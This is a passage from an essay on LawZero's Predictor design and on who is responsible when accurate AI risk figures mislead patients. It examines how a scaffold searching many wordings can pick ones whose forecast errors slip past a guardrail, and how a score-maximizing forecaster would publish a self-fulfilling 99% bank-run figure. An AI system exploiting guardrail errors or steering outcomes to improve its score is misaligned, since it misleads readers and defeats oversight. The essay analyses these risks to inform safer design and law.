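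Searching also makes errors in the forecasts more dangerous. Imagine 1,000 wordings that would each mislead 40% of patients. Suppose the Predictor's forecasts are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The lowest of the 1,000 forecasts would typically be about 27%. The scaffold would choose that wording, and the guardrail would pass it, even though it would mislead as many patients as any of the others. With only five wordings, the lowest forecast would typically be about 35%.

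This weakens one of the intuitions behind LawZero's safety argument, which is that innocent errors rarely all lean in the same harmful direction. If the scaffold searches through the errors, it can pick the ones that lean that way even when most don't. A scaffold that runs a large search over wordings is also at least a step towards the kind of agent that the argument doesn't cover.

LawZero replies that any such goal would be visible. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to make its choices by "explicit, audited criteria", such as calibration measures, fixed sets of tests, or the Predictor's estimates of harm. An auditor could read a rule that says "choose the wording with the lowest forecast of false beliefs" and object to it. If a pharmacy changed "false beliefs" to "refusals to buy", the auditor could see that change too. A chatbot that has learned from human approval to sound reassuring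 has no such written rule for an auditor to inspect.

This is a real advantage, but an auditor can't tell from the rule which wordings it will select. An auditor who approved the search for wordings that cause fewer false beliefs couldn't tell from the code that the winning page was no better than the others. The clinic could reduce the problem by writing a few wordings, testing them on patients, and letting the scaffold use only those that passed. The clinic would lose some of the benefit of tailoring each page to its reader, but that seems acceptable when the forecasts are uncertain.

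### Forecasts that make themselves true

An answer can change the event it describes as well as what people believe about it. Suppose a newspaper publishes the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. If the figure is below 50%, most depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 5%. If the figure is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%.

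| Published figure | Chance of a run after publication | Does the figure stay right? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | No |
| 80% | 95% | No |
| 95% | 95% | Yes |

Both 5% and 95% are "self-consistent", meaning that each is right once people have read it. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(the system releases q))

The "do" means that the Predictor treats the release as an action someone takes, not as a clue about what the evidence already showed. Both figures fit the evidence about the bank, so that evidence can't determine which one to publish.

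*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a smoother version of this example, in which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each would still be right after its release. The paper treats self-consistency as a standard of honesty because readers can rely on such a figure. It also shows that rewarding a forecaster for accuracy doesn't reliably produce self-consistent figures, and that when it does, it can lead the forecaster to prefer some of them over others.

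A small change to the bank example shows why. If the chance of a run after a high forecast were 99% instead of 95%, publishing 99% would give an expected squared error of 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for publishing 5%. A forecaster that cared only about its score would publish 99% and cause the panic, because the outcome is easier to predict when a run is 99% likely than when it is 5% likely. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive from the Predictor, but someone still has to choose which forecast to publish.

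### Who chooses between two right answers?

One way to avoid the choice is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose the chance of a run would then be 20%. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that this describes the wrong situation, since people ask for forecasts in order to read them. If the newspaper published 20%, the real chance would fall to 5%.

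Another way is to start with a guess and keep correcting it. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that work roughly like this. They hold the chance of each outcome fixed while improving the forecast, then update those chances and repeat. These methods don't reward the forecaster for choosing one self-consistent figure over another, but the starting point can determine which one it reaches. In the bank example, a first guess of 40% leads to 5%, and a first guess of 60% leads to 95%, so an arbitrary starting number could produce a bank run that nobody aimed for.

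In LawZero's design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if each possible figure were published, and the scaffold picks one. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to prefer the figure with the lower predicted risk of harm, in this case the 5% figure. Few people would object, but the newspaper would then be helping to prevent a bank run as well as forecasting whether there will be one.

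Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the answer could instead be chosen without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the least committal answer about the future. If that means the figure closest to 50%, the rule can't choose between 5% and 95%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the rule would pick 60%, which is the least stable of the three figures. If the newspaper published 65% by mistake, the true chance would be about 66%, and repeated corrections would raise the forecast towards 90%.

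Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule. The rule starts a list with the chance of a run if the system gives no answer, then adds the chance that would result from reporting that figure, and repeats this step with each new figure until no new ones appear. In the bank example, the list starts with 20%, then gains 5%, and is complete, so the newspaper would report "5% to 20%". This method assumes that a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the individual figures in it would.

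That range leaves out 95%, although 95% would also have come true. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the no-answer figure wouldn't arrive at 95%, but also offers a version that includes every self-consistent figure. That version would report "5% to 95%", which treats both outcomes alike but tells depositors almost nothing. Somebody has to choose between the two versions, as Heitzig accepts, but they can choose once, before anyone knows which banks the rule will affect. Readers may also misread a range, as many people in Savelli and Joslyn's experiments did when they mistook the ends of a temperature range for the day's high and low.

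### What readers of a self-fulfilling forecast get wrong

If the newspaper publishes 5% and a depositor believes it, the depositor has no belief gap, because the chance of a run really is 5%. The depositor can still be badly wrong about the bank, which is fragile enough that a different headline could have made it collapse. Most readers would assume that the figure describes the bank's finances and would have been 5% whatever the newspaper printed, just as a forecast doesn't change the chance of rain. A depositor who knew how fragile the bank was might move some savings elsewhere, and a regulator might ask the bank to hold more cash.

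The newspaper could explain that the forecast depends partly on its own publication, and that a forecast of 95% would also have been right if published instead. But depositors would react to that explanation too. If the Predictor estimated that adding it would raise the chance of a run to 30%, the newspaper could no longer accurately publish 5% beside it. The newspaper might leave the explanation out to keep depositors calm, knowing that they would then think the bank was sound. Although its 5% forecast would be exactly right, the newspaper would intend depositors to believe something false, which is deception on the traditional definition.

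## Who is responsible when users are misled and nobody lied?

A company can break consumer law by misleading people even if nobody lied or meant to mislead, because the test under American and European rules is a page's likely effect on readers. Other laws require a guilty state of mind. Much of the EU's AI law on misread outputs protects the staff who run a system rather than the public who read its answers. In the drug example, most of the moral responsibility usually falls on the deployer, who chooses the question, the display and the audience.

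### Laws that judge the effect

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its main policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. The FTC (2016) restated this test in an enforcement policy.

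A company is liable if reasonable consumers take a false message from its page, even if the number on the page is accurate. Misleading a "significant minority" of them is enough. Four in ten readers of the online pharmacy's page with the green tick conclude that the side effect can't happen to them. That is surely a significant minority, and the FTC normally treats health and safety claims as material, so the dispute would be about whether those readers were reasonable.

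If the page showed only "2%", the pharmacy would have a decent defense. The FTC quotes an old decision that an advertiser isn't liable just because a few people think all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. Reading 2% as zero is arguably a mistake of that kind, although that decision concerned an insignificant share of readers, not 40%. The defense is much weaker for the green tick, because a tick usually means something is fine. It is also weak for a page headed "Is this drug right for you?" that leaves out a safer drug.

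The FTC also considers an advertisement's audience. It judges an advertisement aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially open to exaggerated hopes. It judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The same "2%" could therefore be deceptive when shown to a patient, even if it would be acceptable to show a doctor.

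Fine print often doesn't correct a misleading headline. The FTC found that a headline by Litton, the microwave oven maker, had misdescribed which service agencies it had surveyed. A fine-print note saying the survey covered only Litton-authorised agencies didn't correct this. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it printed "2% of patients" in large type and revealed at the bottom of the page that all of those patients were under 50.

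But companies don't have to tell consumers everything that might help them. The FTC once dismissed a complaint that unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska misled tourists into thinking Alaska Natives had made them by hand, because nobody had shown that tourists believed this. Surveys and tests of what people take from an advertisement count as evidence, and a study that measured the belief gap would be the same kind of evidence.

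The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is more explicit about true statements. Under Article 6, a company's presentation of a product can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct". To count as misleading, the presentation must be likely to deceive the average consumer about a listed matter, such as the product's risks, and likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities can stop such a practice without proving intention or negligence.

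The pharmacy may itself have produced the evidence for that last condition. If a follow-up to its sales test showed that the green tick increased sales of the drug because people misread it, its own records would show that the display had changed people's decisions.

These laws apply to businesses that deal with consumers, so they would cover an online pharmacy or a health app. They may not cover a public hospital, and the FTC has little authority over most nonprofits.

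### Laws that require a guilty mind

US securities law requires an injured person to prove more. Suppose the drug's manufacturer tells investors that the Predictor puts the risk of a serious side effect at 2%, but doesn't mention that it gives 8% for people who carry a certain gene. An investor who sues for damages under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, must prove "scienter", which *Half Truths, Not Pure Omissions*, by the law firm Cadwalader, explains as an intent to deceive. Lower courts also accept some kinds of recklessness. A manufacturer that had simply never checked the risk for carriers would have a good defence.

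If a rule like this governed medical displays, it would give deployers a reason not to check whether readers understood them. A pharmacy that surveyed its readers and found that 40% had misread the page would face more legal risk than one that never ran a survey. The FTC's test mostly avoids this problem, because a misleading page can be unlawful even if the deployer didn't know it was misleading.

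Securities law has a useful way to separate misleading answers from silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2024, Macquarie owned a business that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined. Its share price fell by 41%, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

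Moab argued that Macquarie had broken a separate rule requiring companies to disclose known trends that might affect their income. The Court held unanimously that breaking that rule wasn't enough for private investors to sue under the part of Rule 10b-5 in dispute. They can sue over a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information, but not over a pure omission, where the company says nothing and its silence has no special meaning. Courthouse News quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling the parents is a pure omission, while telling them "I had dessert" is a half-truth.

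The rule doesn't protect patients, but the distinction between pure silence and half-truths is helpful. If the scaffold returns "noprediction" and nobody has told patients what that means, this is close to pure silence. If a clinic has a patient's positive gene test and still shows them the 2% average, it has told a half-truth, because the test changes what the number means for that patient.

The omission of the safer drug is harder to classify. A second drug with a 0.5% risk doesn't change the first drug's 2% risk, so mentioning it isn't obviously a qualification of that number. It becomes one if the page invites patients to treat the answer as advice on which drug to take. The Supreme Court's decision wouldn't settle this because, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for Pure Omissions* points out, the Court left open when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

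### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act bans some uses of AI that manipulate or deceive people. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists conditions that must all hold. Someone must market or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

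The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added the words "or effect" so that the ban wouldn't be limited to systems intended to change behaviour. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 29* adds that a company needn't have intended to cause significant harm, but makes some allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that the company couldn't control or reasonably foresee.

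The pharmacy's green tick might fall under this ban, particularly if the pharmacy knew why it sold more of the drug. A clinic that printed "2%" in good faith almost certainly wouldn't. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. It adds that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

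Other parts of the Act fit the problem of misreading better, but they mainly protect the people who deploy or oversee a system. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop or market the system, to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people who oversee it can interpret its output correctly and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine too much. This would help a doctor who checks the Predictor's answers, but it does little directly for a patient who reads "2%" at home, because the patient isn't overseeing the system.

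| EU rule | Who must comply | Whom it mainly protects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (AI Act, Article 5) | Providers and deployers | Anyone whose behaviour the system distorts | Since February 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Support for AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Staff and others who run the system for them | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
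| Information for deployers and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Deployers and human overseers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain | People whom a defective product injures | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule. A tool that predicts drug risks for patients would probably have to comply from August 2028 if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If a company launched it before then, most of these duties would apply only if its design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to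 comply.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for putting most of the burden on providers even though the design of a display and the context in which people use it also cause over-reliance. That criticism fits the patient's case well, because the pharmacy could replace an explanation with a green tick even if the provider gave it a perfect manual.

### Product liability and the problem of proof

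The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, what instructions came with it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's explanatory text, a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

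A pharmacy could argue that its "2%" is information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient could reply that the fault lies in how the software presents its answers, not in the information. It isn't clear which argument would win.

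It may also be hard to sue the right company. The directive mainly makes manufacturers liable, so a clinic that only displays another company's software might not be liable unless it has substantially modified the product.

Even a patient who sued the right company would struggle to prove that the display caused their injury. Suppose 10,000 people see the pharmacy's green tick. In the earlier example, 4,000 of them would conclude that the side effect can't happen to them, and 3,200 of those would buy the drug. With a 2% risk, 64 of those buyers would have the side effect.

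With the plain sentence, 3,000 of those 4,000 people would have understood the risk, and 900 of them would have decided against the drug. If those 900 had taken the second drug instead, they would have had four or five cases of the side effect rather than about 18. The green tick therefore caused about 13 or 14 of the 64 injuries. Each of the 64 patients can show only about a one-in-five chance that the tick caused their injury, well below the "more likely than not" standard that many courts apply. The new directive lets courts presume causation in some technically complex cases, but the patient must still show that causation is likely.

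If patients could sue only one at a time, the pharmacy might never pay for injuries it had certainly caused. A regulator doesn't face this problem, because it can judge the display by its effect on all 10,000 readers. This is a strong argument for rules about misleading displays as well as a right to compensation.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. If neither the maker nor the user can predict what a learning machine will do, blaming them for the result seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

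This argument has some force when a number is wrong. If the network gave 2% when the evidence supported 8%, perhaps nobody could have foreseen that particular error. But in the patient's case the number was right, and the reader misunderstood it. That misunderstanding depended on choices people had made about which question to put to the Predictor, which facts to include, how to word the answer and who would see it.

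Deployers also don't need to predict what each patient will think. A pharmacy can find out what share of its readers misunderstand a page, just as a ladder manufacturer can find out how often people fall from a particular design without being able to predict who will fall. Matthias's argument depends on the people in charge being unable to foresee the harm, and here they can foresee it quite well.

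A responsibility gap might return if the scaffold wrote a new sentence for every patient and nobody checked the results. The deployer would still be responsible for choosing that arrangement when it could have used a few tested sentences. A defender of Matthias could reply that this fault may be small compared with the resulting harm. That seems right, and it is a reason to compensate patients even when nobody is seriously at fault, but someone could still be responsible for the display.

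The more likely problem is that too many people share the responsibility. One organisation trains the Predictor, a software company builds the scaffold, a hospital buys the product and a doctor sends the patient a link. Each could assume that somebody else has checked whether patients understand the answer.

A sensible way to divide the work is by who can find out what. The developer knows which groups the data cover and how well the Predictor has performed on them, so it should tell the hospital. The hospital can talk to patients, so it should find out what they believe after reading the page. If the software company controls the wording, it has to help fix any problems. The hospital could pay someone else to do its share of the testing, but it would still be responsible for making sure it was done.

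### Three versions of the same mistake

How much blame each side deserves depends on the details. In the following three cases, a patient on the pharmacy's website gets an accurate estimate of 2% for the risk of a side effect, concludes that it can't happen to them, buys the drug and has the side effect.

In one case, the patient is careless. The pharmacy's page shows in large type that about two in every hundred patients like this one will have the side effect, and it gives the second drug's lower risk. When the pharmacy tested the page, nine in ten readers understood it. The patient scrolls past it to the "buy" button. The pharmacy has done what anyone could reasonably ask, so the mistake is mainly the patient's, although few people would want to blame the patient harshly, because the patient is the one it mostly hurt.

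However, the pharmacy shouldn't be too quick to call patients careless. The FTC notes that reasonable consumers may only glance at a headline. If the page had put "2%" at the top and explained it four paragraphs down, the pharmacy should have expected many people to miss the explanation.

In another case, the pharmacy uses the green tick, and its staff compared sales but never tested what readers take the tick to mean. They meant no harm, but researchers have been publishing evidence for decades that people misread probabilities, and checking would have been easy. If 40% of readers misunderstand a page, the chance that 20 randomly chosen readers will all understand it is about 1 in 27,000, so asking 20 customers to explain the page in their own words would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

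The pharmacy is negligent here. It can't blame the patient for not reading more carefully, because the explanation wasn't on the page.

In the worst case, the pharmacy has run that check, knows that four readers in ten misunderstand the tick, and keeps it because it increases sales of the drug. The patient reads the same page and suffers the same injury as in the untested case, but the pharmacy's conduct is much worse, because it has knowingly let thousands of people believe something false in order to make money. That is about as wrong whether or not it counts as obliquely intending to mislead them.

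A deployer who keeps a display knowing that some people misread it isn't always this bad. Suppose a clinic found that its alternative page left fewer patients thinking they were safe but convinced many others that the drug would probably harm them, and they stopped a treatment they needed. Keeping the old page while looking for a better one would be reasonable. Higher sales aren't a good reason to keep a display that people misread.

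These cases also show that one side's blame doesn't reduce the other's. A patient's carelessness wouldn't make the pharmacy's decision to keep the tick on the page any better. But compensation is a definite sum that somebody has to pay, so the Product Liability Directive lets courts reduce an award when the injured person was also at fault.

### What a reasonable duty would include

Before launch, a deployer should test what people believe after they read the page. Asking whether the page was clear isn't enough, because someone who is confident that 2% means zero will say yes. The pharmacy should ask readers how likely they are to get the side effect, what the number refers to, and whether they think a safer drug exists.

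Small tests can find large problems, but measuring an improvement takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misreading from 40% to 10%, the pharmacy would need about 30 readers for each version of the page. For a fall from 40% to 28%, as in the clinic example, it would need about 240 per version. A small clinic may not have that many suitable patients, so it would make sense for the software company to run the larger tests and share the results.

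The page should also state which group the number describes and what the risk would be without the drug. The studies of weather forecasts and framing give some support for this. If the deployer left out important information, such as a gene test, it should tell the patient and explain how much that could change the answer. It should also say whether anyone has compared this drug with others.

After launch, the deployer should keep checking what patients understand, because they may be older than those in the test or may read the site in translation. The pharmacy could question a small random sample of readers every month and compare their beliefs with the numbers they saw. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle requirements such as keeping overseers aware of over-reliance. Checking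 whether a patient understands one number is easier, but a checklist that only confirms that an explanation appears on the page wouldn't show whether patients understood it.

A deployer that discovers a misreading should correct it, including for people who have already seen the page. If 10,000 people saw the green tick, then 6,200 bought the drug, and many may still be taking it. Changing the website helps only future customers, so the pharmacy should also write to those who have already bought the drug. A 1964 statement on cigarette advertising, which the FTC quotes, supports this by holding a seller responsible if a product creates a false impression and the seller doesn't take adequate steps to correct it.

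The deployer's duty can't be to prevent every misunderstanding. Some of the remaining one in ten readers will have skimmed the page, and others will have firm beliefs that no wording would change. Once the page is accurate, tested and easy to read, the deployer has to keep improving it only if a better version exists at a reasonable cost. Nor is the deployer responsible for everything that others do with the answer. If a patient posts a screenshot of "2%" and a stranger with a different illness relies on it, the pharmacy has done nothing wrong, unless it encouraged people to share answers that way.

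### Objections to the duty

An obvious objection is cost. The EU has weakened the AI Act's literacy rule, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* justifies the change partly by the burden on smaller companies. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to help them develop that understanding.

Cost should affect how much testing a deployer does, but it rarely justifies doing none. In a 1947 negligence case, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a full test of the pharmacy's page costs $50,000, and each serious side effect costs $100,000. With 10,000 readers, replacing the green tick would prevent about $1.35 million of harm. With only 300 readers, it would prevent about $40,000, which is less than the test costs. But a small pharmacy could question 20 customers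 instead, or use a page that a larger company had tested.

A stronger objection is that the duty could make deployers withhold useful answers. Under the half-truth doctrine, saying nothing is often safer than saying something incomplete. A cautious hospital might have its scaffold return "noprediction" to every question about drug risks, or add so many warnings to each answer that nobody reads them. Regulators could reduce this danger by promising not to penalise deployers who test their pages properly and fix the problems they find. They would also have to accept that a small share of misreadings will remain, since no deployer could promise to prevent them all.

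The deployer only has to avoid creating false beliefs and correct the ones it finds. Some people will find this duty paternalistic, because the clinic decides what else to tell a patient who wants only a number. Withholding the number until the patient passed a quiz would be paternalistic, since adults are entitled to that information, but the duty doesn't require this. The deployer should measure success by what patients believe, not by which drug they choose. A patient who knows that the second drug has a lower risk may still prefer the first, perhaps because it works better, and a clinic would be overstepping if it treated this choice as a failure.

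Finally, users have a duty to understand what they read, especially when a mistake could affect someone else. A parent who chooses a drug for a child should take more care than someone idly looking up a rain forecast. The law already allows for this by using the standard of a reasonable or average consumer, not the least attentive one. But this duty depends on having the means to meet it. We can fairly expect patients to read a short page about a drug they are going to take, but not to know already about the safer drug that the page leaves out, when they went to the page to learn about their options.
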